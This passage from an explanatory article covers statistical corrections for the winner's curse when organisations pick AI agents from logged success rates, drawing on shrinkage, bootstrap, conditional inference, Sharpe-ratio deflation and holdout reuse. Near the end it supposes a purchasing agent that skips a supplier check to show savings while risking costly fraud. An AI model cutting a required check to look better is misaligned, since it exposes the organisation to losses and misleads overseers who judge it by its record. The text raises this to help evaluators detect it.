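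If an agent succeeds at x of n tasks, the probability of that record is proportional to pˣ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. Bayes's rule multiplies this by the prior, which gives

pᵃ⁺ˣ⁻¹ × (1−p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ˣ⁻¹.

This is another beta distribution, with parameters a+x and b+n−x. Its mean is the adjusted success rate:

(a + x) / (a + b + n).

The prior therefore acts like 99 extra tasks, of which 89.1 succeeded. An agent with 49 successes in 50 tasks has an adjusted rate of (89.1 + 49)/(99 + 50), or 92.7 per cent. An agent with 490 successes in 500 tasks has the same observed rate, but its adjusted rate is 96.7 per cent.

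| Record | Observed rate | Weight on the agent's own record | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 9% | 90.9% |
| 49 of 50 | 98% | 34% | 92.7% |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 67% | 93.3% |
| 490 of 500 | 98% | 83% | 96.7% |

Shrinkage can change the ranking when records differ in length. Here the agent with 190 successes in 200 tasks moves ahead of the one with 49 in 50. If all the records are equally long, the order stays the same and only the expected success rates change.

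Under this method, there is still about a one in nine chance that the agent with 49 successes in 50 tasks has a true rate below 90 per cent. An organisation that requires 90 per cent might accept that risk for drafting emails but not for sending payments.

In practice nobody knows the spread of true rates, so the organisation has to estimate it by subtracting the variance due to luck from the variance of the observed rates. Suppose the agents average 90 per cent over 50 tasks each, and their observed rates have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, which is a variance of about 26.8. Luck accounts for about 17.8 of that. The remaining 9 is the estimated variance of the true rates, which gives them a standard deviation of about 3 points.

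This estimate is unreliable for a small group. With twenty agents, the estimate of the real variance would typically be off by almost 9, as much as the real variance itself. About one time in seven, the estimate would be zero or less, and the formula would then give every agent the same adjusted rate. A team with few agents would do better to try several plausible values for the spread and see whether its decision changes.

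A worse error is to estimate the prior from only the selected agents. Suppose the organisation kept only the logs of agents in the group above with at least 48 successes in 50 tasks. Their observed rates would average 97.0 per cent and would be so similar that luck could explain all the differences. The method would therefore give each agent an estimated true rate of 97.0 per cent, although their true rates would average 92.3 per cent.

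The agents also have to be comparable. Suppose that invoice agents have true rates of around 97 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and contract-reviewing agents around 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A contract agent that gets 44 of 50 tasks right has an adjusted rate of 82.7 per cent within its own group. If the organisation pools equal numbers of both kinds, the average rises to 88.5 per cent and the spread widens so much that the same agent's adjusted rate becomes 88.1 per cent. If an agent is built on a new and much better model, its predecessors' average may pull its estimate too low.

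### What shrinkage guarantees

The best-known result about shrinkage doesn't depend on a correct prior. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that shrinking estimates of three or more averages toward a fixed point can reduce their expected total squared error, whatever the true averages are, if the estimates have bell-curve errors of known and equal size. The same holds for shrinking toward the group's own average when there are four or more.

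Shrinking each agent's observed success rate toward the group average can reduce the total error across agents, but an organisation usually cares about the one agent it has chosen. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris showed the difference in the 1970s, using the first 45 at-bats of 18 baseball players in the 1970 season to predict each player's batting average for the rest of it. The raw averages had about 3.5 times the total squared error of the shrunken ones. The top player, Roberto Clemente, had started with .400, which shrinkage reduced to .290. He hit .346 over the rest of the season, so the shrunken figure was slightly worse than the raw one. Clemente had already won several batting titles, but the method did not use that information.

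Efron's 2011 paper *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* describes a version that needs no particular shape for the prior. Let z be an observed value with a bell-curve error of variance σ², and let f(z) describe how common each observed value is across the whole group. Then

adjusted value = z + σ² × (slope of log f at z).

If scores just below z are more common than scores just above it, an agent that scores z is more likely to be a lucky weaker agent than an unlucky stronger one, so the formula lowers its score. With 200 tasks per agent, σ is about 2.1 points. The correction near 95 per cent is then about 0.6 points if the number of agents there halves with every 5-point increase in score, and 3.1 points if it halves with every 1-point increase.

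The formula needs a good estimate of the slope at the top of the ranking, where there are few agents. Efron worked with measurements of thousands of genes, but with twenty agents the estimate would be little more than a guess.

### Resampling the tasks

The bootstrap, which estimates the effect of luck by resampling existing data, takes another approach. Xu and colleagues developed their version for leaderboards. It needs every model's result on every task, in a table with one row per task and one column per model. The method then

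- draws some of the rows at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the models' results for each task drawn;
- ranks the models again on the drawn tasks;
- takes the new winner and subtracts its score on the full set of tasks from its score on the drawn ones;
- repeats this thousands of times and averages the differences;
- scales the average down to suit the full number of tasks, and subtracts it from the real winner's score.

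From a benchmark of N tasks, Xu and colleagues take only N⁰·⁹ in each draw, which is 268 out of 500. With full-sized draws, the observed gaps between models would count as real, although many of them are luck. The winner would then change too rarely, and the method would underestimate the bias. Smaller draws are noisier, so nearly tied models change places more often. The method multiplies the average difference by √(268/500), or 0.73, to return it to the scale of the full benchmark.

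In February 2026, two of the 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified tied for first place with 79.2 per cent. Because of the tie, Xu and colleagues averaged the corrections for first place (1.12 points) and second place. The average was 0.90 points, which lowered both scores to 78.3 per cent. During 2025, the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and 7 of those rises were smaller than this correction.

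The same draws show how uncertain the order is. The top three models came first in 30.5, 29.0 and 26.4 per cent of them. Xu and colleagues put models in the same tier if their ranges of plausible ranks all share at least one rank. With ranges that cover 80 per cent of the draws, the top tier contained 13 models. With the more cautious 95 per cent ranges, it contained 24.

To test the correction, Xu and colleagues split each of 14 benchmarks into random halves, chose a winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the error from 1.96 points to 0.18. It was less accurate on short benchmarks. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, which had only 25 tasks in each half, it left 3.2 of the original 7.8 points of error. On a set of airline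 customer-service tasks of the same size, it subtracted 1.6 points too much.

Xu and colleagues also simulated 100 versions of SWE-bench Verified in which they knew each model's true score, and compared several corrections for the winner:

| Correction | Average overstatement left (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Beta-binomial shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Bootstrap with full-sized draws | 0.46 | 1.62 |
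| Bootstrap with smaller draws | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Bias estimated by splitting the tasks | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Shrinkage removed only 22 per cent of the bias, probably because the leaderboard includes both very weak and very strong models. A beta distribution fitted to all of them is wide, so the formula treated most differences as differences in ability and subtracted only 0.3 points. But many models near the top were almost tied, and luck played a large part in which one came first. An organisation that compares a few good agents with many failed experiments could correct too little in the same way.

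Even the best correction left a typical error of about 1.5 points, as the last column of the table shows. It removes the average advantage of coming first, but it can't adjust for a particular winner being luckier or less lucky than winners usually are.

The bootstrap suits leaderboards better than the live records of many agents, because it relies on all candidates having attempted the same tasks. It also works poorly for perfect records. An agent with 50 successes in 50 tasks scores 100 per cent in every draw, so resampling its record can't reveal how much of the score was luck. The bootstrap can correct that score only through draws in which a rival also scores 100 per cent. Shrinkage is therefore a better choice for a team that sees many perfect records on short tests.

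The bootstrap can also correct too much when the winner really is far ahead. In one simulation, two models with true success rates of 50 and 60 per cent attempted 500 tasks. The winner's score was almost exactly right on average, but the bootstrap still subtracted about 0.2 points. When tasks are related, the bootstrap can correct too little, and this error can be larger. On a set of telecom customer-service tasks, the correction for first place rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points when Xu and colleagues accounted for how tasks about the same kind of problem succeed or fail together. The tasks covered only three kinds of problem, so the 1.05 figure is also rough.

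### Conditioning on the win

Economists have developed a third method, which estimates the winner's true success rate from its score, given that the score was high enough to win. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) derives this method for results with normally distributed errors.

If the candidates' results are independent, the winner's score follows a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score, because a lower score would not have won. The corrected estimate is the true success rate at which the winner would have had a 50 per cent chance of scoring at least as high as it did, given that it won. This estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Repeating the calculation with 2.5 and 97.5 per cent gives the ends of a 95 per cent interval.

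For example, suppose each agent attempts 200 tasks, the standard error is 2 points, and the winner scores 96 per cent. An ordinary 95 per cent interval runs from 92.1 to 99.9 per cent. The corrected results depend on the runner-up:

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate for the winner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 95.8% | 90.3% to 99.9% |
| 95% | 93.9% | 81.0% to 99.6% |
| 95.5% | 90.9% | 66.4% to 99.1% |

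The estimate barely changes when the winner is six tasks ahead of the runner-up, but the lower end of the interval drops to 66 per cent when the lead is only one task. This is because a narrow win is compatible with a wide range of true rates. If the true rate were 85 per cent, the winner would almost never score above 95.5 per cent, but when it did, its score would probably be only just above that. A score just above the runner-up's is therefore no evidence against a low true rate, because the calculation leaves out the fact that winning would have been very unlikely.

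*Inference on Winners* gives a real example of this. In a fundraising experiment, a charity sent 50,083 people either a standard letter or one of 36 variants that offered to match donations. The best variant raised an average of $1.52 per person, with an ordinary interval from $0.83 to $2.20. The second-best raised $1.51. The conditional estimate for the best variant was −$7.49, with an interval from −$47.66 to $1.42, although a donation can't be negative.

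In simulations based on these data, the ordinary estimate was almost always too high, by a median of 61 cents. The conditional estimate removed most of this bias, but its typical error was slightly larger, at 65 cents. An organisation that wants the closest single estimate may therefore gain nothing from the conditional method, even though it is less biased.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a simpler version of the conditional approach. For a test at the 10 per cent level, the best candidate passes only if its p-value is less than a tenth of the next smallest. In the earlier example with 40 pairs of agent and permission, the two smallest p-values were 0.0005 and 0.0014. The top pair passed the Bonferroni test but would fail this one, which requires a p-value below 0.00014. A strong rival is not evidence against an agent, so this is a poor rule for deciding whether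 an agent is good enough.

One way to avoid very wide intervals is to make each agent's interval wide enough that all of them probably contain the agents' true success rates. With twenty agents and a standard error of 2 points, each interval extends about 6 points either side, so a winner with 96 per cent would have a lower limit of about 90. The width doesn't depend on the runner-up's score, but it is greater than necessary when one agent is clearly ahead.

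Andrews and colleagues combine the two in a hybrid method, which starts with an even wider interval of this kind and applies the conditional calculation only inside it. For the charity, the hybrid interval ran from $0.19 to $1.47, so the winning letter would probably raise some money but less than the original estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, describes the wide starting interval as a limit on the final one's length.

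The improvement comes with a weaker guarantee. A conditional interval is right 95 per cent of the time for each possible winner, while a hybrid interval is right at least 95 per cent of the time on average over all the candidates that might have won. If a weak agent occasionally wins by a fluke, the hybrid interval can be badly wrong when it does. In a later version of the paper, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021) consider the conditional guarantee more natural when people care about a specific winner, such as one particular letter, and the average guarantee more natural when they are judging a selection procedure. The conditional guarantee therefore suits an organisation deciding whether to give one agent access to payments. If the organisation promotes hundreds of agents a year by the same rule, the average guarantee may be enough.

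*Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the corrections to every position in a ranking. Scores near the bottom tend to be too low, so these corrections could help an organisation that is about to retire its weakest agents.

### Finance's adjustment for the number of attempts

Investment analysts can test thousands of trading strategies on the same historical prices, and they often report only the best one's results. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio in 2014 to correct for this. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return, so a high ratio means steady gains.

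The correction first works out how high the best ratio would be if no strategy had any skill:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))].

N is the number of independent strategies the analyst tried, and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. The function z(q) is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability q, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. The expression in square brackets approximates m(N), the average value of the highest of N such draws. For twenty strategies, it gives 1.90, while the exact value is 1.87.

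The second step measures how far the winner's ratio, SR, exceeds this bar:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²)].

T is the number of returns in the record, and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. The skewness of the returns, g₃, measures how lopsided they are, and the kurtosis, g₄, measures how often extreme values occur. Occasional large losses lower the resulting probability because they make a Sharpe ratio less reliable.

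Bailey and López de Prado give the example of a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over five years of daily returns. On its own, this would be overwhelming evidence of skill. But the analyst had tried 100 independent strategies, and the best of them would be expected to reach about 1.8 even if none had any skill. The deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.90, below the usual standard of 0.95. If the analyst had tried only 46 strategies, the deflated ratio would have been just over 0.95.

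A result of 0.95 is stricter than it sounds. If twenty strategies had no skill, the best would reach 0.95 only about 4 times in 1,000, because the threshold SR₀ already allows for the luck of the best strategy and the second step also allows for the luck of a single strategy.

The same idea works for success rates. If twenty agents have an average rate of 90 per cent over 200 tasks each, luck alone would put the best at about 94 per cent. A leader with 96 per cent should therefore be compared with 94, not 90. This comparison can show whether the leader is likely to be better than the rest, but it doesn't estimate the leader's true rate, so it can't show whether the agent meets a fixed requirement.

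This method needs much less data than the others. A team that has deleted the losing agents' logs can still use it if somebody remembers how many agents there were and roughly how much their results varied. Its main weakness is that it relies on this count, and people forget or hide attempts. For M similar strategies with an average correlation of ρ, Bailey and López de Prado suggest estimating the number of independent strategies as ρ + (1 − ρ)M, so 100 strategies with a correlation of 0.5 would count as about 50. If some candidates really are better than others, the variance V will include those differences and the threshold will be too high.

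### Does a Bayesian need a correction?

Bayesian statisticians have a strong argument that the last two methods are unnecessary. They argue, as some of them also do about stopping rules, that the posterior, or updated belief, depends only on the prior and the data. Whoever picked the winner used the same data, so learning that an agent won adds no information. The posterior for an agent should therefore be the same whether someone chose the agent in advance or because it came first.

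The earlier group of agents shows that an estimate can need no further correction for selection after shrinkage. Suppose that true rates follow the prior, with a mean of 90 per cent and a standard deviation of 3 points. Among agents that get 49 of 50 tasks right, those that came first among twenty and those that were the only agent tested have the same average true rate, 92.7 per cent. Shrinkage has already removed the winner's curse, so a further deduction for having beaten nineteen rivals would make the estimate too low.

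*Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference* (Dawid, 1994) examines the difficulty with this argument. Suppose an analyst with no strong beliefs uses a flat prior, which treats every true success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If an agent succeeds in 49 of 50 tasks, its estimated success rate is then 50/52, or 96.2 per cent, even if it was the best of a thousand agents. That seems absurd given the winner's curse.

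The mathematics is still consistent. If true rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, agents would differ so much that the one with the best record would usually be the best agent, and luck would matter little. The absurd result comes from applying that prior to agents whose true rates are all close to 90 per cent. Stephen Senn, who revisited Dawid's paradox in 2008, also emphasised how much the answer depends on the prior.

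A wrong prior causes the largest errors in the estimates for the agents that people select. Suppose the analyst thinks that true success rates have a standard deviation of 6 points when the real figure is 3. An average agent, with 45 successes in 50 tasks, still gets the correct estimate of 90 per cent, but an agent with 49 successes gets 95.4 per cent instead of 92.7. A check on typical agents wouldn't reveal this mistake, which would inflate the estimates for nearly every agent the organisation promoted.

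In a larger test of shrinkage, Andrews and colleagues simulated choosing the top third of neighbourhoods in the 50 largest US commuting areas, based on estimates of how much children who grow up there later earn. Ordinary 95 per cent intervals almost never contained the true average of the chosen neighbourhoods. Shrinkage with a bell-curve prior left the estimate too high in some areas and too low in others, because the prior didn't match the real distribution. Even so, it usually had the smallest typical error of the methods they compared. This is a good reason to use shrinkage for a best guess but to distrust its narrow intervals.

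Daniel Yekutieli's 2012 paper, *Adjusted Bayesian Inference for Selected Parameters*, identifies a second condition, which concerns how the selection happened. For example, two suppliers each present an agent with 49 successes in 50 tasks. The first tested many agents once each and shows only those with at least 48 successes. The second tested one agent repeatedly until it scored at least 48, then deleted the earlier results.

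The usual calculation is right for the first supplier's agent and gives an estimate of 92.7 per cent. Weak agents rarely passed, so passing is evidence of quality. The second supplier's agent was certain to pass eventually, however weak it was, so the only evidence of its quality is that it passed with 49 and not 48 or 50. For each possible true rate, the analyst therefore has to divide the probability of 49 successes by the probability of at least 48. The estimate then falls to just under 91 per cent, barely above the group average.

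This is still ordinary Bayesian reasoning, with an accurate description of how the data arose. But the buyer needs to be told what the supplier did, because the two records look identical.

Robert Stambaugh's *Inference about Survivors* (2011) applies similar reasoning to investment funds. Suppose an organisation retires any agent that gets fewer than 45 of 50 tasks right in a window, and one agent has survived three windows with scores of 45, 47 and 46. Its survival adds no information, because it follows from those scores. If the organisation knew the prior distribution of agents' success rates from another source, it could use the agent's record without correcting for survival.

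An organisation that has to learn the prior from the survivors' logs alone will set it too high. In the earlier cull of identical agents, it would shrink each record toward 92.7 per cent instead of 90, so the posterior for every agent would be too high. The retired agents' results matter even when assessing a single survivor, because they are evidence about the group.

An agent's survival can also be evidence of its quality. If managers retired agents partly because of customer complaints that never reached the log, a surviving agent probably had fewer complaints, and its log alone would understate its quality. Adjusting for missing records can therefore raise or lower the observed success rate, depending on why the records are missing.

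The Bayesian argument is persuasive when an organisation has all the candidates' records and enough comparable agents to estimate the prior. In that case, it should use shrinkage and not deduct anything more for the number of candidates. When a supplier has shown only its best result, the argument still holds in principle but is little help, because the buyer knows neither the prior nor how the supplier chose what to show.

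### What each method needs

| Method | Information needed | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Successes and tasks for all comparable candidates | An adjusted rate for each agent | A wrong prior, especially one based only on winners |
| Bootstrap | Every candidate's result on the same tasks | An adjusted rate for each rank, and plausible ranks | Short tests, perfect records and related tasks |
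| Conditional inference | The winner's and runner-up's scores and their standard errors | An estimate and an interval for the winner | Very wide intervals after a narrow win |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | The number of attempts and the spread of their results | Evidence that the winner beats luck | An incomplete count of attempts |

When results are independent, conditional inference needs only one losing record, the runner-up's, so it can be used even if most of the others are missing. However, that record must belong to the real runner-up. In the example with 200 tasks, if the runner-up's score of 95.5 per cent is hidden and a rival's score of 93 per cent is used instead, the winner's estimate rises from 90.9 to 95.8 per cent.

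All four methods also treat each logged outcome as correct. If reviewers' silent repairs have raised a group's logged success rate from 90 to 97 per cent, as in the earlier example, shrinkage will pull each agent's estimate toward 97 per cent, and the bootstrap will resample outcomes that already include the repairs. The methods also don't correct for undiscovered failures or for confident wrong answers that an automatic scorer accepts.

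The methods also cannot account for a change in the work. If users kept the hard tasks for themselves, an adjusted rate of 92.7 per cent could be accurate for easy tasks and still be ten points too high for the tasks the agent will receive after promotion. The organisation has to test the agent on the new work to find out whether the rate still holds.

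## Testing the chosen agent on new tasks

An organisation can run a fresh test, which is an evaluation on tasks that played no part in choosing the agent, instead of correcting the old record. This removes the winner's curse even if nobody remembers how many candidates there were or how the rejected ones did.

### Why the luck doesn't carry over

The chosen agent was probably lucky on its first tasks. The new tasks did not influence the choice, so the agent's luck on them averages zero.

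The best of the twenty identical agents, with a record of 97 per cent, will therefore average 90 per cent on another 50 tasks. In the earlier group, whose true rates varied around 80 per cent, the agent with the best record, 93 per cent, will average 84 per cent on a fresh test. The winner's curse formula gave the same figure, but using it required knowing the number of candidates and the spread of their true rates.

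Pooling the old and new results reintroduces half of the error. The top scorer among the identical agents would have a success rate of 93.5 per cent over all 100 tasks. The simplest rule is to judge the agent on the fresh test alone. This discards some information, and a team that has every candidate's record could instead use shrinkage to combine both sets of results.

The winner's curse also returns if several finalists take the fresh test and the organisation promotes the top scorer. If five finalists each had a true success rate of 90 per cent and attempted 200 tasks, the winner's score would be about 2.5 points too high on average.

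### Running the test

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a procedure for agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. Much of it also suits an ordinary promotion, where the organisation would

- freeze the agent, including its model, instructions, memory and tools;
- write down the pass mark, the number of tasks and what counts as a failure;
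- draw new tasks at random from the work the agent will do after promotion;
- have someone with no stake in the result score the agent's original outputs, before any reviewer corrects them.

If developers use the results to improve the agent, the improved version needs to be tested on new tasks. Lonkar therefore recommends logging which version used which tasks and whether its developers saw the results. An automatic scorer also needs checking, because a change to an agent can alter the style of its answers, and the scorer may start to rate them too highly. For every new version, Lonkar compares the usual scorer with a more trusted one, such as a panel of people, on a separate sample of tasks. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation, not on a real agent.

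The main drawback is the number of tasks required. The earlier pass mark of 188 successes in 200 tasks tests for a true success rate above 90 per cent. An agent with a true rate of 95 per cent passes 80 per cent of the time. An agent at 92 per cent also deserves promotion but passes only about 18 per cent of the time. Giving that agent an 80 per cent chance of passing, without making it easier for unqualified agents to pass, would take about 1,300 tasks. At ten tasks a day, the shorter test lasts 20 days and the longer one more than four months, though a sequential test could end sooner.

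Only the chosen agent has to be tested, so the test needs few tasks compared with the search. If the organisation has already run twenty candidates on 50 tasks each, testing the chosen agent on 200 more adds a fifth to the total. The agent can also do useful work during the test if a human still approves its actions.

### How a test wears out

Writing new test tasks takes a lot of work, so teams reuse old ones. Each time developers see a score, they learn something about those particular tasks, and that influences the next version they submit.

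*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much selection can inflate scores in competitions like those on Kaggle, where participants submit answers to a set of questions and see how many are right. Suppose there are 4,000 yes-or-no questions. A participant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent, and then answers each question by a majority vote among the sets kept. By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions are enough to reach about 57 per cent. The participant knows nothing about the subject and would still score 50 per cent on new questions.

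A team can do much the same thing without intending to cheat, by trying 400 small changes to an agent's instructions and combining the ones that raised the score.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what participants learn from each submission. It announces a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the announced score can rise at most about 20 times from 0 to 100 per cent, however many submissions there are. This limits the number of possible sequences of announcements. The participant's next submission depends on the test questions only through the announcements so far, so Blum and Hardt can treat the problem as one of multiple comparisons and add up the chances of error over all possible sequences.

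Ignoring constants, the worst error on an ordinary leaderboard grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. Under the Ladder, it is at most about (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by 1.26.

The right margin is hard to know in practice, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it to one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They call this a heuristic because the usual significance test isn't strictly valid when submissions depend on earlier scores. It still worked in their experiment with 4,000 random labels. The ordinary leaderboard's score moved far from the true score, while the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would be expected to produce in the best of that many random submissions.

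Blum and Hardt's other experiment is evidence that reuse is often less harmful than it could be in theory. They applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The original leaderboard had hardly overfitted, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking. They suggest that people who only check whether a new version is clearly better than their last one are already following something like the Ladder.

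The protection depends on knowing who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when one participant holds several accounts, the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten teams in one company would count as one participant with ten accounts if they shared what they learned about a test.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, take a different approach, the reusable holdout. When developers ask how well a version does, their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares its result on the developers' own data with its result on a hidden test set. If the two are close, Thresholdout returns the result on the developers' own data, so they learn almost nothing new about the test set. If the two differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test result with random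 noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise ensures that no single test item has much effect on the answers, so developers can't tune a version to particular items. A larger budget weakens this protection, and a larger test set or more noise strengthens it. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the test's size. The limit is high for 10,000 items but much lower for the 50 or 100 tasks that many teams use to test an agent.

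### Test reuse in self-improving systems

Sun and colleagues, who ran the forest-cover experiment described earlier, designed a stricter version of this idea called REUSE. The system that proposes changes receives no scores, only the result of which change, if any, was promoted. To be promoted, a change must beat the current version on the reused test items, and the required p-value depends on how many sequences of decisions were possible up to that point.

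For example, suppose there are eight candidates per round and the system has made two promotions before round 100. Those promotions could have happened in any two of 99 rounds, with any of eight candidates each time, which gives 310,464 possible histories. Under the 5 per cent error limit for the whole run, each candidate in round 100 needs a p-value below about 2 in 10 trillion. A candidate whose results differ from the current version's on 200 items would have to do better on about 150 of them. Choosing one candidate per round on separate data, before using the test, raises the p-value threshold about 500-fold.

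With 2,000 test items, REUSE made 3.2 promotions per run and improved the final program by 7.02 percentage points, almost as much as simply promoting whichever change scored best. None of its promotions over 30 runs was false. Other common ways of searching did worse, and in one of them 20.7 per cent of promotions were false. REUSE probably gained so much because it allows more error in the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find.

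The reported gain was also more accurate under REUSE. The reused items overstated the final improvement by 0.05 points, compared with 0.43 under the simple rule. Both errors are small compared with the 7-point gain, so a team that only wants a better program gets little from the extra strictness. That strictness matters more if each promotion also gives the program new permissions. Sun and colleagues tested only one kind of task, in which a program can classify thousands of items cheaply. Agents' tasks usually cost far more.

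In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what to report after a search has ended. They tuned the instructions given to eleven openly available language models on maths and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, using two tuning methods and four spending limits. That made 176 combinations. Each search produced a shortlist of versions, which they scored on questions the search hadn't used.

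Their method, SIREN, splits those questions into two halves ten times. Each time, it uses one half to weight the shortlisted versions, with higher weights for better scores, and measures their weighted average performance on the other half. They compared this with reporting the best version's score on all the questions. The best score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and tuning method, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. For maths questions tuned by random search, the best score correctly showed whether tuning had helped in 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN.

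These figures overstate the winner's curse. They measure error against the performance of SIREN's weighted mixture of versions, and the weights are nearly equal. A version that scores 40 per cent gets a weight of 52.5 per cent, against 47.5 for one that scores 30. The best version beats such a mixture mainly because it really is better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this difference and also compared each method's estimate with the performance, on fresh data, of what that method would deploy. The typical errors were then 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were correct about the benefit of tuning in 165 of 176 cases.

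The likely reason is that the search had not used these questions. Testing on them had already removed all of the winner's curse except the part that comes from choosing among a shortlist, before SIREN was applied.

### What a spotless record rules out

For serious failures, such as deleting a customer's data, an organisation usually hopes to see none at all. If an agent fails with probability f on each task and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the solution:

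f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tasks, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

If the organisation picked the agent from 20 candidates because its record was clean, the bound is too low. Suppose that all 20 have a failure rate of 1 per cent. Each has about a 5 per cent chance of 300 clean tasks, so the chance that at least one manages it is about 63 per cent. The Bonferroni correction replaces 0.05 with 0.05/20, which doubles the bound to about 6/n:

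| Clean tasks | Upper bound, agent chosen in advance | Upper bound, agent chosen from 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean tasks, or 6,000 after such a selection. If an agent chosen for 3,000 clean tasks completes another 3,000 without a failure, the organisation gets the same bound from the second record alone as from pooling both records with the correction.

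Good agents can fail this test. An agent that fails once in 3,000 tasks on average is three times as reliable as required, but has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. If the organisation decides in advance to allow one failure, it needs about 4,700 tasks to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000.

The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If reviewers catch only half of an agent's failures, the bound doubles again. Unrecorded corrections have the same effect.

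For the most severe failures, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite an estimate for self-driving cars that follows the rule of three. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles, so showing with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car is no worse would take 275 million miles without a death.

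### Steady gains that hide a large loss

The finance researcher Andrew Lo invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners to show how misleading a good record can be. *Econbrowser on Hedge Fund Risk* (2011) recounts that it would have turned $100 million into $2.7 billion between 1992 and 1999 without a losing year. The same money in the S&P 500 index would have grown to $367 million. The fund sold insurance against a stock market crash. It collected premiums every month, and no crash in that period was large enough to ruin it.

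Real funds have failed this way. *Option Strategies*, a paper on the risks of selling such insurance, quotes a letter from the fund manager Victor Niederhoffer to investors whose money was gone: "We were successful for a long time. This time we did not succeed".

An agent can build the same kind of record. Suppose a purchasing agent saves $5 per order by skipping a check on the supplier, but one order in 2,000 goes to a fraudster and costs $20,000. Fraud then costs an average of $10 per order, so skipping the check loses a net $5 per order. But the agent has a 61 per cent chance of completing 1,000 orders without a fraud, in which case its log will show a saving of $5,000.

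Selection makes this worse. If ten agents skip the check and ten careful ones save only $3 per order, the best record after 1,000 orders will almost certainly belong to an agent that skips it. Testing the chosen agent on another 1,000 orders doesn't solve the problem, because it has the same 61 per cent chance of completing them without encountering fraud. The organisation would learn more by reading how the agent handled a few orders, or by deliberately including some fraudulent suppliers in the test.

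### New permissions and new versions

Neither the rule of three nor a fresh test covers tasks unlike those in the record. If an agent has looked up 3,000 customer records without an error but has never deleted one, its record puts no upper bound on how often it would delete the wrong entry.

A record that mixes easy and risky work has less obvious gaps. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age. If only 60 of the agent's 3,000 clean tasks involved closing an account, the upper bound on its failure rate for that kind of task is about 5 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. *CUBICS* (2026) likewise estimates the reliability of machine-learning components separately for each kind of situation.

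This is possible only if the log has enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides when to intervene in a car's driving. The software can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. They found that if the log counts failures without recording their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. An agent's log has the same weakness if it uses one label for both a needless request for help and an unauthorised payment. Salako and Muhammad's example log also records the software version and driving conditions for each decision.

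The organisation can have the agent propose deletions for a human to check before letting it delete anything. This provides fresh evidence of the agent's judgement on the new work, but doesn't test what happens when a deletion goes wrong.

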